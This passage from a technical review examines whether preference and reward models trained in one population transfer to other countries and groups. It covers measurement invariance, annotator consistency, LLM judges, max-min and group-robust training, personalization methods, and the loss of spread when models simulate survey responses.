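3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

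Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½ · d, plus the two errors of h*, which together are β.

A developer can estimate d without labels. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), the developer can approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measuring how often it fails. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has found no situation shift. But the joint error, β, depends on what people in both populations choose, so a behaviour shift can make β large even when d is zero. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) therefore treats a low joint error as a condition for the bound to be useful. Wu and Choudhury's bound for translated reward models does not include this term.

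In the two-group example from the beginning, both groups type the same prompt, so d = 0. A model trained on group A errs 10% of the time in group A and 80% of the time in group B, but the two terms that a developer can check without asking anyone in B add up to only 0.1. The theorem still holds because β is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which nobody could have known from the prompts.

No statistic calculated from prompts alone can show whether population B's preferences differ from population A's. If B's members all came to agree with A, their prompts could stay the same, and the statistic would not change.

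False alarms are also possible. A classifier can always tell Korean text from English, which makes the bound too loose to rule anything out, yet Hong and colleagues found that English-trained reward models often work well on Korean text. In practice, a change in the inputs is a good reason to collect labels, but finding no change is not much reason to skip them unless something in the inputs, such as a user's stated faith, tracks what people want.

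### Does the question mean the same thing in both countries?

Collecting choices or ratings in both countries solves the problem only if people there understand the task in the same way. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both annotators can have stable, genuine preferences and still be answering different questions. When Ali and colleagues found men less likely than women to call an answer toxic, the ratings couldn't show whether the men saw less harm or used the word more sparingly.

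Psychologists call the property at stake measurement invariance. They usually model a person's answer to a questionnaire item as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The trait is what the questionnaire is meant to measure, such as carelessness at the wheel. The loading is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and the intercept is the answer expected from someone whose trait score is zero. Suppose drivers in two countries are equally careless, with an average trait score of 2 and a loading of 1. The intercept is 0 in one country but 0.5 in the other, where a translated phrase sounds milder. The average answers will be 2.0 and 2.5, and an analyst will report a difference in driving that doesn't exist.

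Researchers test for a mismatch in stages, first checking whether the same items group together in each country. If the loadings are also equal, which is called weak invariance, it is reasonable to compare how a trait relates to other things across countries. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts, or strong invariance.

Questionnaires about driving often lack full measurement invariance. *Measurement invariance of the Driver Behavior Questionnaire across samples of young drivers* (Mattsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015) compared young drivers in Finland and Ireland. Of the kinds of behaviour the questionnaire covers, only slips reached partial strong invariance, meaning that some items passed and others didn't. Lapses reached partial weak invariance, so a researcher who compared the two countries' average scores for lapses could be comparing how people use the answer scale.

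The failure isn't universal. In *Measurement invariance of the driving inattention scale (ARDES) across 7 countries*, 12.3% of the intercepts and only 0.8% of the loadings differed between countries, which the researchers considered close enough for comparisons. This suggests that people in different countries agreed about which items are signs of inattention but sometimes differed in how readily they admitted to them.

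Asking annotators to choose between two answers removes the intercept problem. Someone who rates everything ten points too high adds ten points to both answers, so the difference between them stays the same. But it doesn't remove the problem with loadings. If one country's annotators reward warmth when asked for the more helpful answer and another's reward detail, their choices will differ even if they would want the same answer for themselves. Researchers can detect this through interviews or by checking for differential item functioning, which means looking for items that people from two countries answer differently even though their overall scores match.

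### Annotators who contradict themselves

Asking people the same question more than once reveals answers that don't reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Repetition won't reveal that people in two countries understand a question differently, because each group can answer consistently under its own interpretation.

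Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings on that theme by the variance expected in random sets of that annotator's ratings. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. They report that removing the less consistent half flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

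This matters for comparisons between countries. If inconsistent people give lower ratings, a country whose annotators were more tired or worse briefed would look more tolerant of harm. But the 18.6% needs care for several reasons:

- The verdicts came from simulated panels of five people. The study's appendix counts 17 flips when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. The headline figure may add the two together, in which case removing inconsistent annotators flipped about 11% of verdicts.
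- The study gives no figure for removing a random half, which would also flip some close votes.
- The ratio penalises people who make distinctions. An annotator who rates a mild question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 90 has a high variance within that theme, while someone who gives both 90 has none.

The last point could partly explain the link with harm ratings, since people can easily be consistent by calling everything in a theme harmful. Filtering on this measure might then remove careful people and leave strict ones.

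The problem also doesn't seem to come from a few bad annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to the ratios, and its estimates imply that about half of the variation not explained by personal characteristics came from the theme and only 11% from lasting differences between people. Age, politics, education and religion predicted almost nothing. The model did not include country as a predictor, so the study doesn't show whether a filter would remove a larger share of the data from some countries than from others.

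Their practical proposal, which avoids the disputed ratio, is to show each annotator 5 to 8% of the items twice, at least 20 items apart. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Doing this in every country would show whether a reward model is less accurate where annotators' choices are less repeatable.

### Can a language model stand in for local judges?

Many of the studies so far saved money by using a language model to judge the answers. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) tested how well such judges match people in 12 countries. Five annotators per country read 31 short scenes, most of them conversations with a chatbot, and said whether the AI had shown a problem such as political bias or stereotyping, which produced 1,860 labels. The scenes covered 11 underlying questions, such as whether helping someone with a practical task also endorses the false belief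 behind it.

The majority answer was the same in every country on only one of the 11. For instance, annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than those elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that the researchers chose for their main experiment, matched the local majority 67.7% of the time. Ayad and colleagues conclude that all the judges tended towards one typical view and varied less from country to country than the people did.

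That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't establish how much of the variation was cultural. Each country's annotators read scenes written for their own country, so the situations differed as well as the people. Agreement within countries was also low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it was 0.28 overall, ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. When five annotators agree that little, their majority answers will differ between countries by chance alone, and a judge that is only more consistent would then appear to ignore cultural differences. Having a second panel in each country read the same scenes would show which differences replicate.

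The same uncertainty affects the main experiment, in which Gemini scored conversations set in each country on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 for political bias when no country was specified and 1.2 when the setting was Egypt. Changes in the scenario, Claude's behaviour and Gemini's scoring standard could all have contributed to that drop.

A judge with one fixed view is worse for measuring transfer than a noisy one, because its errors favour the imported model. Suppose a judge labels group B's test data but chooses as members of A would. The imported model will seem to err 10% of the time and the local model 90%, so the measured transfer gap will be −80 percentage points when the true gap is +60.

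## Can one reward model serve many groups, including new ones?

One reward model can serve several groups if its input includes something that distinguishes them, such as a group label or a few of the user's earlier choices. A group that was absent from training is harder to serve. Among the main designs, only Group Preference Optimization has been tested on whole groups missing from its training data, and that test used answers to opinion surveys rather than choices between chatbot answers. Training a separate model for each country, as Oh and colleagues did, does not help a new country until it has its own annotators.

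### Protecting the worst-off group

A pooled reward model tends to favour the larger group, as in the opening two-group example. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) measured this effect using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes. The table shows the percentage of choices that one pooled reward model predicted correctly as the larger group's share of annotators grew. The last column weights each group by its number of annotators.

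| Ratio of annotators | Larger group | Smaller group | Average, groups equal | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 60.8 | 64.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 68.9 |

At a 10:1 ratio, the model predicts the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. A developer who looked only at the average over all users would miss this, because that average is 68.9%, slightly better than with equal groups.

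*MaxMin-RLHF* replaces the average with a rule from social choice theory, which is to do as well as possible by whoever is worst off. It trains the chatbot to maximise

min over groups u of E[r_u(answer)] − β · KL

where r_u is group u's own reward model and KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. The method has three steps:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
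2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, refit each model to its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.
3. Train the chatbot, at every step, to please the group whose expected reward is currently lowest.

The method needs no group labels, and the finished chatbot needs no information about the user because it treats everyone the same. This requires a compromise between groups. In the two-group example, always giving answer 1 satisfies 90% of group A but only 20% of group B. The best a chatbot can do for the worse-off group is to give each answer half the time, which satisfies 50% of each group.

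In one test, GPT-4 preferred the max-min chatbot to the original in 57.5% of comparisons when judging by one group's taste and 60.0% when judging by the other's. A chatbot trained with a pooled reward model scored 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when their ratio was 10:1. The max-min chatbot apparently learned from equal groups, so the equal-groups result is the fair comparison. The test used only 50 prompts, so the max-min chatbot's eight-point advantage for the second group amounts to about four prompts.

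Taking a minimum across groups also requires their scores to be on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't supply one, so adding a constant to all of group B's scores could stop B from counting as the worst-off group without changing any prediction about B.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by comparing prediction losses instead of scores. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimization.) The language model reads the group's name or number as part of the prompt, and training minimises

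max over groups g of L(model, choices of g)

where L is the DPO loss. Each time the model trains on a choice, the algorithm raises the weight of that person's group, by more if the loss was large. Groups with high accumulated losses therefore have more influence on later training.

This objective gives a limited guarantee about transfer. The loss on any mixture of the training groups is a weighted average of their separate losses, so it can't exceed the highest of those losses. If a developer trains on 70% A and 30% B and the users turn out to be 70% B, the bound still holds. The bound doesn't cover a third group. The model would receive a label it had never trained on, and its output would depend on what the underlying language model associated with that label.

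A group can have a high loss because its choices are hard to predict, even if the model serves it well. If people in one group choose at random, no model can get its average loss on them below 0.69. For a group whose members agree 90% of the time on every pair, a perfect model's loss is 0.33. The algorithm would keep shifting weight to the random group, although nothing could improve its predictions there. Subtracting a local model's loss from each group's loss, as the transfer gap does, would fix this but requires a local model for every group.

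Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected, which removes all disagreement within the country. Over five training runs, the method gave the worst-off country a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training did. It put extra weight on two countries, which were Egypt and Japan if the study numbers the countries in the order it lists them. Japan had the most data, with 712 questions, and China had the least, with 309, so a shortage of data doesn't explain which countries did worst. All five countries contributed training data, so the experiment didn't test the method on a new country.

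### When the worst-off group is also small

A separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment from *MaxMin-RLHF* with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF brought the two groups close to parity only once the minority reached about 20%.

Their alternative learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data. A language model turns each answer into a list of d numbers, and a second list, θ_u, says how much each number counts towards group u's score. MaxMin-RLHF estimates all of θ_u from group u alone. SharedRep-RLHF assumes that

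θ_u = B · w_u

where B is a table with K columns, one for each underlying trait, and w_u says how much group u cares about each trait. All the groups help to estimate B. If d is 1,000 and K is 16, a small group's own data has to settle only 16 numbers instead of 1,000. The developer must know which group each annotator belongs to, or work it out with a clustering step like the one in MaxMin-RLHF.

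The next table shows how well the chatbots' answers matched the minority's preferences. A chatbot trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for maths.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
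| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For film reviews, sharing helped at every minority size. For maths, it helped minorities of up to 10% but hurt those of 15% and 20%. The SharedRep score for maths also tended to fall as the minority supplied more data. This is odd, and may mean that the published margins of error understate how much results vary between training runs.

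These experiments used computed scores for qualities such as brevity and positive sentiment instead of preferences from people. The researchers gave both groups a shared preference for short reviews in one task and for correct answers in the other. Groups with less in common would presumably gain less. The idea is still useful for transfer, because a new group could keep B and estimate only its own K weights. Methods that learn from a user's examples do something very similar.

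### Learning a new group from examples

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, train a small additional network to predict a group's preferences from a handful of examples. Each example pairs a question and one possible answer, written as a list of numbers x, with the share of the group that chose that answer, y. In training, the program picks a group, shows the network m of its examples and asks for the rest. The network learns to maximise

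Σ log p(y_i | x_i, the m examples)

summed over the hidden answers. After practising on many groups, it has learned how a group's known opinions bear on its unknown ones. A new group has to supply some examples, but nobody has to retrain the network.

The experiments used real survey answers from 22 demographic groups in the United States and from 14 countries, and tested the network on groups it had not trained on. On average, its predictions were closer to the groups' answers than the best existing methods' predictions were, by 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. Those averages don't show whether its predictions were worse for any one country. The task was easier than predicting a new country's reaction to new material, because groups in these surveys answer many of the same questions. The network could have trained on how Germans and Brazilians answered a question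 before predicting how Nigerians would answer it.

In a later comparison on national survey answers, however, Oh and colleagues found that Group Preference Optimization did barely better than a reward model with no local information.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, work with individuals. They assume that each person has an ideal point in a space of possible answers and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. Person i's ideal point is a blend of K prototypes that everyone shares:

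a_i = w_i1 · p_1 + … + w_iK · p_K

The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The training data determine the prototypes and the space. For a new user, the model keeps both fixed and uses some of the user's choices to estimate only the weights. For someone who has made no choices yet, it can use the average of earlier users, which brings back the problem of the majority.

The blend limits which new groups the model can represent. Suppose answers lie on a line from 0 (very traditional) to 1 (very secular), with prototypes at 0.2 and 0.6. If everyone in a new group wants answers at 0.9, the model can place them no higher than 0.6, so it predicts that they will choose an answer at 0.5 over one at 0.9. More examples won't help, because no blend of the prototypes reaches 0.9. Lu and colleagues' driver model had the same kind of limit, since adjusting its 12 weights couldn't produce a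 reaction missing from the German data.

PAL therefore needs a varied training population, but its real data had little variety. Chen and colleagues tested it on choices between summaries, choices between generated images, and partly synthetic data built from invented personas. They say that strict annotator instructions had removed much of the disagreement from existing datasets. PAL could match much larger reward models on such data, but these tests couldn't show much benefit from modelling differences between people.

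*Variational preference learning* represents each user's taste without prototypes. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), one network takes a user's past choices and produces a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that summarises the user's taste. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so each answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes r(answer, z). Training adjusts both networks to make the recorded choices probable. Because z is a distribution, the system can measure its uncertainty about a user and pick the questions that would reveal most, so it needs far fewer of them. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends this method by making z affect the score strongly when a user's choices give a clear signal and weakly when they don't.

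The original study tested the method in three simulated robotics environments and on two language tasks with conflicting preferences. These tests can show that the method separates users who want opposite things, but not how it would handle someone from a country with no training data. The first network has only learned to summarise the kinds of people it was trained on, so it may not give an unfamiliar kind of user a sensible z.

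### Do psychological theories help?

In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use established theories of personality, culture, values, morality and beliefs about the world to predict preferences. They trained five versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the Community Alignment data, one each for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. Each model reads a user's ethnicity, age, gender, education and political leaning, writes a rationale based on the five theories, and then predicts which answer the user will choose.

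For the training data, another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the rationales from each person's demographic details and the answer they had picked. Nobody measured the users' personalities or values, and Dey and colleagues call the rationales plausible explanations rather than facts about the person's inner state.

Dey and colleagues then tested their models on PRISM, which they had not used for training. The Brazilian model correctly predicted 68.70% of choices in Brazil, against 63.45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google. The Indian model scored 64.20% in India, against Gemini's 59.34%. They report that their models beat every baseline in all five countries, including the United States, but they highlight the gains in Brazil and India.

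The study describes this as success without task-specific supervision, which is true only in that the models hadn't been trained on PRISM. Each was trained on between 92,348 and 192,696 preference pairs from its own country, machine-translated into English where necessary. A sixth country would therefore have to collect its own data.

PRISM has few participants from most countries, so the tests may have been small. If each percentage is a simple share of test pairs, the Brazilian figures are possible only with at least 476 pairs and the Indian figures only with at least 514. Reliably detecting gaps of about five points would take roughly 1,100 to 1,300 pairs, assuming the two models differ on a fifth of the pairs and each person contributes 19. If the tests were close to the minimum size, both gains are uncertain.

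Even a solid gain over Gemini could come from general practice at the task rather than from learning something specific to Brazil or India. The models had trained on tens of thousands of people's choices between chatbot answers, and Gemini had not been trained this way for the task. Testing the French model on Brazilians would separate the two explanations, but the baselines don't include a model from another country.

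They do include a version trained with ordinary rationales instead of theory-based ones, which should isolate the effect of the theories. But on a second benchmark, that version got only 53.25% of choices right, nine points below the Llama model before any of this training, so something other than the missing theories may have lowered its score.

Dey and colleagues also compared the models' answers with survey answers and descriptions of cultural norms from each country. They report that the models improved on the best baseline by 8.59% on average, ranging from about 14% in India to 2% in France. On moral questions, the French and Brazilian models did worse than Gemini. The French model scored 0.650 to Gemini's 0.681, and the Brazilian model scored 0.708 to Gemini's 0.726.

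### Who was missing from training?

A user who is new to a model may still come from a population the model has learned from. The table shows whose preferences each method learned in the main experiments and what was new in the test.

| Method | Source of the preferences | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | GPT-4 playing annotators | Users from the same groups |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Survey answers from five countries | No new country |
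| SharedRep-RLHF | Automatic scores | Prompts |
| Group Preference Optimization | Survey answers from 22 US groups and 14 countries | Whole groups |
| PAL | Choices of summaries and images; invented personas | Users |
| Variational preference learning | Simulated robotics and two language tasks | Users |
| PALMs | Chatbot choices by people in five countries | A dataset from the same countries |

Only the PALMs results combine several countries with real people's choices between chatbot answers. The Group Preference Optimization results are the only ones from groups absent from training. Wu and Bodhwani point out that tests on held-out questions, groups, combinations of attributes and later time periods each measure a different ability, so success on one is weak evidence of success on another. For example, a model that handles new users well may have learned only to sort people into types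 found in its training data.

A reward model's average accuracy on new users can hide low accuracy on those from unfamiliar populations. If 95% of new users come from familiar populations and the model predicts 70% of their choices correctly, it could predict only 45% correctly for the other 5% and still score 68.75% overall.

### Do group labels stereotype people?

A model that receives a group label may treat a person as a typical member of the group, or as a caricature of one. In one example from Dey and colleagues, a young, left-leaning Hispanic graduate in the United States rejected an answer that recommended planners and fixed times for keeping to a routine with ADHD. The language model's explanation was that his cultural background "may value collective rather than individual achievement".

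He had given no such reason. The same set of rationales says he likes structured solutions when explaining the answer he chose, then says the rejected answer may be too rigid for him. Explanations this flexible could justify either choice. Two annotators rated how well a sample of the rationales applied their theories to the profiles, but nobody asked the people described whether the rationales were accurate.

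Stereotyping can also make predictions worse, which gives developers a way to test for it. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how far the model's answers are from the group's real answers, first without the label and then with it. Suppose 55% of a group support a policy. A model that predicts 50% without the label and 80% with it has moved in the right direction, but its error has grown from 5 points to 25. They also recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, to check whether the label makes the model predict differences that don't exist.

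Labels take users almost no effort to provide, they can help when groups really differ, and developers need them to find out which populations a model serves badly. Wu and Bodhwani consider labels easiest to defend when they are used to define a population and check how well a model serves it, rather than to assume what its members think.

The main alternative is to infer a person's taste from their own choices. There is some evidence that this works better. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' experiments on PRISM, examples of a person's earlier choices helped more than basic personal details did.

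Learning from examples doesn't remove stereotyping altogether. Group Preference Optimization learns from a group's real answers, but when the group is a country, it still makes the same prediction for everyone in it. PAL's prototypes and the summaries in variational preference learning are unlabelled, but these methods may still treat a user who has made two choices like everyone else who made the same two. Wu and Bodhwani note that a hidden type can predict choices well without corresponding to a real community or value.

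The other drawback is that each user has to supply data. Suppose there are two types of user, and people side with their own type 65% of the time when the types disagree. If the system assigns each user to the type that matches most of their choices, it will be right for 76% of people after five comparisons and about 91% after 19, and it will need about 29 to reach 95%. These numbers include only comparisons on which the types disagree. If they disagree on one ordinary prompt in five, a user has to make about 25 choices to provide five useful ones, unless the system selects its questions, as variational preference learning can.

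Until then, a model that starts from the average of its known users will serve people from a new population worst, because they differ most from that average. If their tastes also lie outside the range of the training data, the model may only use their choices to match them to the nearest type it already has.

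## Can a model reproduce the range of opinion in a country?

So far, models can reproduce only part of the range of opinion in a country. Training a model on survey answers usually brings its average answer closer to the country's. But models trained for different countries can end up much more alike than the countries are, and a model often predicts the same answer for too many people within a country. More survey data can restore the variety, although a model can have the right amount of variety and still be wrong about which opinions people hold.

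### The same average, different opinions

Suppose people in two countries rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage who give each answer.

| Country | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 3 | 1.84 |
| United | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.45 |

A model that always answers 3 matches both averages perfectly, but nobody in the divided country gives that answer.

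Researchers mostly use two measures to compare whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 1.6 points. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far two distributions are from their average, so it depends on how much they overlap and ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a country picks 5, predicting that everyone picks 4 gives the same Jensen-Shannon distance as predicting that everyone picks 1, while the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4.

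### Survey answers as training data

Surveys have measured values in far more countries than preference datasets cover well. *PLURAL* bases its synthetic preferences on one such survey, the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. The researchers drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept the 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and dropped 18 about other matters, such as whether elections are fair. Language models then wrote five preference pairs for each person on each group of questions. The paper reports about 500,000 pairs, although five pairs for each of 2,000 people and 41 groups make only 410,000.

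They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies against GLOBE, an independent study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE scores each society on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and acceptance of hierarchy. Each copy answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, such as whether to compete with colleagues for a promotion. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared each copy's average with its country's GLOBE score.

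Training reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%. For India, 5,000 rows of training data based on real survey answers cut the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for 5,000 rows generated from invented personas.

### Five countries, five similar models

The models trained with DPO were much more alike than the countries. Averaged over the nine dimensions, two countries' GLOBE scores typically differed by 0.494 points, while two countries' models differed by 0.089, about 18% as much. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to write the preferred replies without using the rejected ones, preserved 23% of the difference after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The data therefore contained more national difference than DPO preserved.

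This compression can make the transfer gap between two models small even if their countries differ. Training cut the Indian model's error from 1.304 to 0.943, which still left it nearly twice as far from India as one country typically was from another. *PLURAL* doesn't report how well another country's model would have done on India's scores, but two models' errors can't differ by more than the distance between the models. If the other model was 0.089 points from the Indian one, using it would have reduced India's 0.361-point improvement by at most 0.089. At least three-quarters of the gain would then have come from a change that both models shared.

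In the human evaluation, 176 people in three countries judged which model's answers were more typical of their country. Of these, 104 compared the new models with the original one, and the other 72, in India and Brazil, compared them with models trained on Community Alignment. In the second comparison, the estimated probability of choosing the new model was 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil, and only the Indian result was clearly above chance.

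These results probably overstate how noticeable the difference would be in ordinary use, because the researchers showed evaluators only dilemmas from the 36 on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. They also asked evaluators which answer fitted their own values, but reported only the judgements about the country. The two can differ. One Japanese evaluator described a society that values harmony, then added, "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity."

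The GLOBE test can't detect that kind of disagreement, because it uses one average per country and dimension.

### One answer for nearly everyone in Nigeria

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured the range of answers within countries. Each model received a profile of about 60 words describing a real participant in the World Values Survey, including their age, religion, trust in others and how traditional they were. The model then predicted that person's answer to a question. The test had 10,000 predictions from 12 countries and used six questions that were not in the training data.

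Besides accuracy, Ziaei reports the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers. A value of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers, and 0 means the model predicts the same answer for everyone. The next table covers one family of models, from Llama 3.1 70B before any chatbot training through the stages that produced Tülu 3. The Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

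| Model | Accuracy (%) | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 50.3 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, trained further on the survey | 57.9 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

General chatbot training roughly halved the spread of the model's answers while barely improving accuracy. Training on the survey then raised accuracy by eight percentage points but reduced the spread further. In the final model, spread ranged from 0.87 in Britain to 0.11 in Nigeria, yet accuracy was higher in Nigeria (60.9%) than in Britain (53.5%). A model can score well just by repeating popular answers. Always choosing each question's most common answer would be right 52.6% of the time.

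The gap between Western and other countries isn't inevitable. It was at most 0.08 in versions of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and disappeared when Ziaei trained that model on the survey with supervised fine-tuning.

A low spread can also occur when a model predicts well. If every kind of Nigerian in the data is most likely to give the same answer, the best single guess is the same for all of them. Ziaei therefore also drew answers at random from the probabilities that two of the trained models assigned, which should have restored the spread if those probabilities were realistic. For the model in the last row of the table, only 3.7% of answers changed and the overall spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51, so the model's probabilities greatly overstated how much people would agree.

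Survey training still brought the predicted distributions closer to the real ones, reducing the average Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55, because the improvement in the centre of the predictions outweighed the loss of spread. But the base model, whose answers were too varied, had a distance of 0.52, so survey training only roughly reversed the increase caused by chatbot training.

### Why training favours the most common answer

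Suppose 50% of people choose answer A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. In one experiment, Ziaei used reinforcement learning to reward an answer by its share divided by the largest share. A earns 1, B earns 0.6 and C earns 0.4. A model that gives the answers in their true proportions earns

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76

on average, while a model that always gives A earns 1. The reward was meant to encourage a realistic distribution, but each answer is scored separately, so every B or C only lowers the total. In the experiment, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5% and the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21. To reward the right proportions, training would have to score a batch of answers together.

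DPO has a similar effect. In Ziaei's training pairs, the preferred answer is the one a person gave and the rejected answer is one that somebody else gave. Take a question with two answers that split people 60 to 40. DPO reaches its lowest loss when

β × (change in the log-odds of the majority answer) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

where β is the scale factor in the DPO formula. Ziaei set it to 0.05, so the log-odds change by 8.1, which multiplies the odds by about 3,300. A model that started at 50:50 would end up giving the majority answer more than 99.9% of the time. With the value of 0.1 used for *PLURAL*, it would do so 98% of the time. Both studies stopped after one pass through the data, which may be why the models lost only part of the spread.

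In principle, supervised fine-tuning on people's answers doesn't have this problem, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares, here 60% and 40%. In Ziaei's tests on the smaller Qwen model, the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.68 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.62 with DPO.

Repairs after training have had mixed results. Ziaei sent 5% of the questions to a different model that had no survey training, which raised Nigeria's spread from 0.13 to 0.36 on the test data. Asking GPT-4o for the probability of each answer and then drawing from those probabilities raised its spread from 0.61 to 1.34, well past the target, and lowered its accuracy from 51.2% to 39.5%. Accuracy is the wrong score for a model that is meant to show a range of opinion, because some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when it does so. If opinion is split 60:40, a model that always gives the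 majority answer is right 60% of the time, while one that gives both answers in the right proportions is right only 52% of the time.

### Can more survey data restore the range?

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers about as varied as people's. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the rate among people. Before fine-tuning, three of the four small models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too uniform. With enough supervised fine-tuning, the ratios for all four models came close to 1 on two American surveys and the World Values Survey.

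Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the difference between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the model's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts than the true distribution would. A model that predicts answers well enough must therefore produce about the right variety of answers.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still get the share of people who hold each opinion wrong. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, two random people agree 58% of the time. If a model's answers are 30% yes and 70% no, two random answers from it also match 58% of the time, so its ratio is 1. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found a milder version of this problem. Fine-tuning raised the average variance of simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 among people. But a statistical test still distinguished simulated answers from real ones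 on at least 21 of the 22 questions, slightly more than before fine-tuning.

A model can match the distribution of answers to each question and still produce implausible combinations of answers. Suppose half of a population prays daily, half attends a weekly service, and most people who do one also do the other. A model could get both proportions right while assigning the two habits independently. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) therefore models a person's answers together. In its experiments, models that answered questions in a fixed sequence captured the relationships between answers better than models trained on single questions, but usually matched each question's distribution less accurately.

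### New questions and new countries

A developer who already has survey answers from a country may not need a model to predict them. The harder test is predicting answers for a question or country that has no survey data.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models to predict the share of people choosing each answer in the World Values Survey. They tested the models on new questions, new countries and both together. The training data covered 46 countries, and one of the test sets came from eight African countries. The table shows results for the chat version of Llama 3 8B on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. As a check, they also replaced the country named in the prompt with a random one.

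| Test | Before training | Trained, random country named | Trained, correct country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Training questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

For this model, new questions were much harder than new countries. On new questions, it did as well in Africa as in the countries it had trained on. Within Africa, its score dropped from 0.881 on questions it had trained on to 0.783 on new ones. The other Llama model and both versions of Vicuna, an older chatbot, followed the same pattern, but three versions of Qwen did not on this measure.

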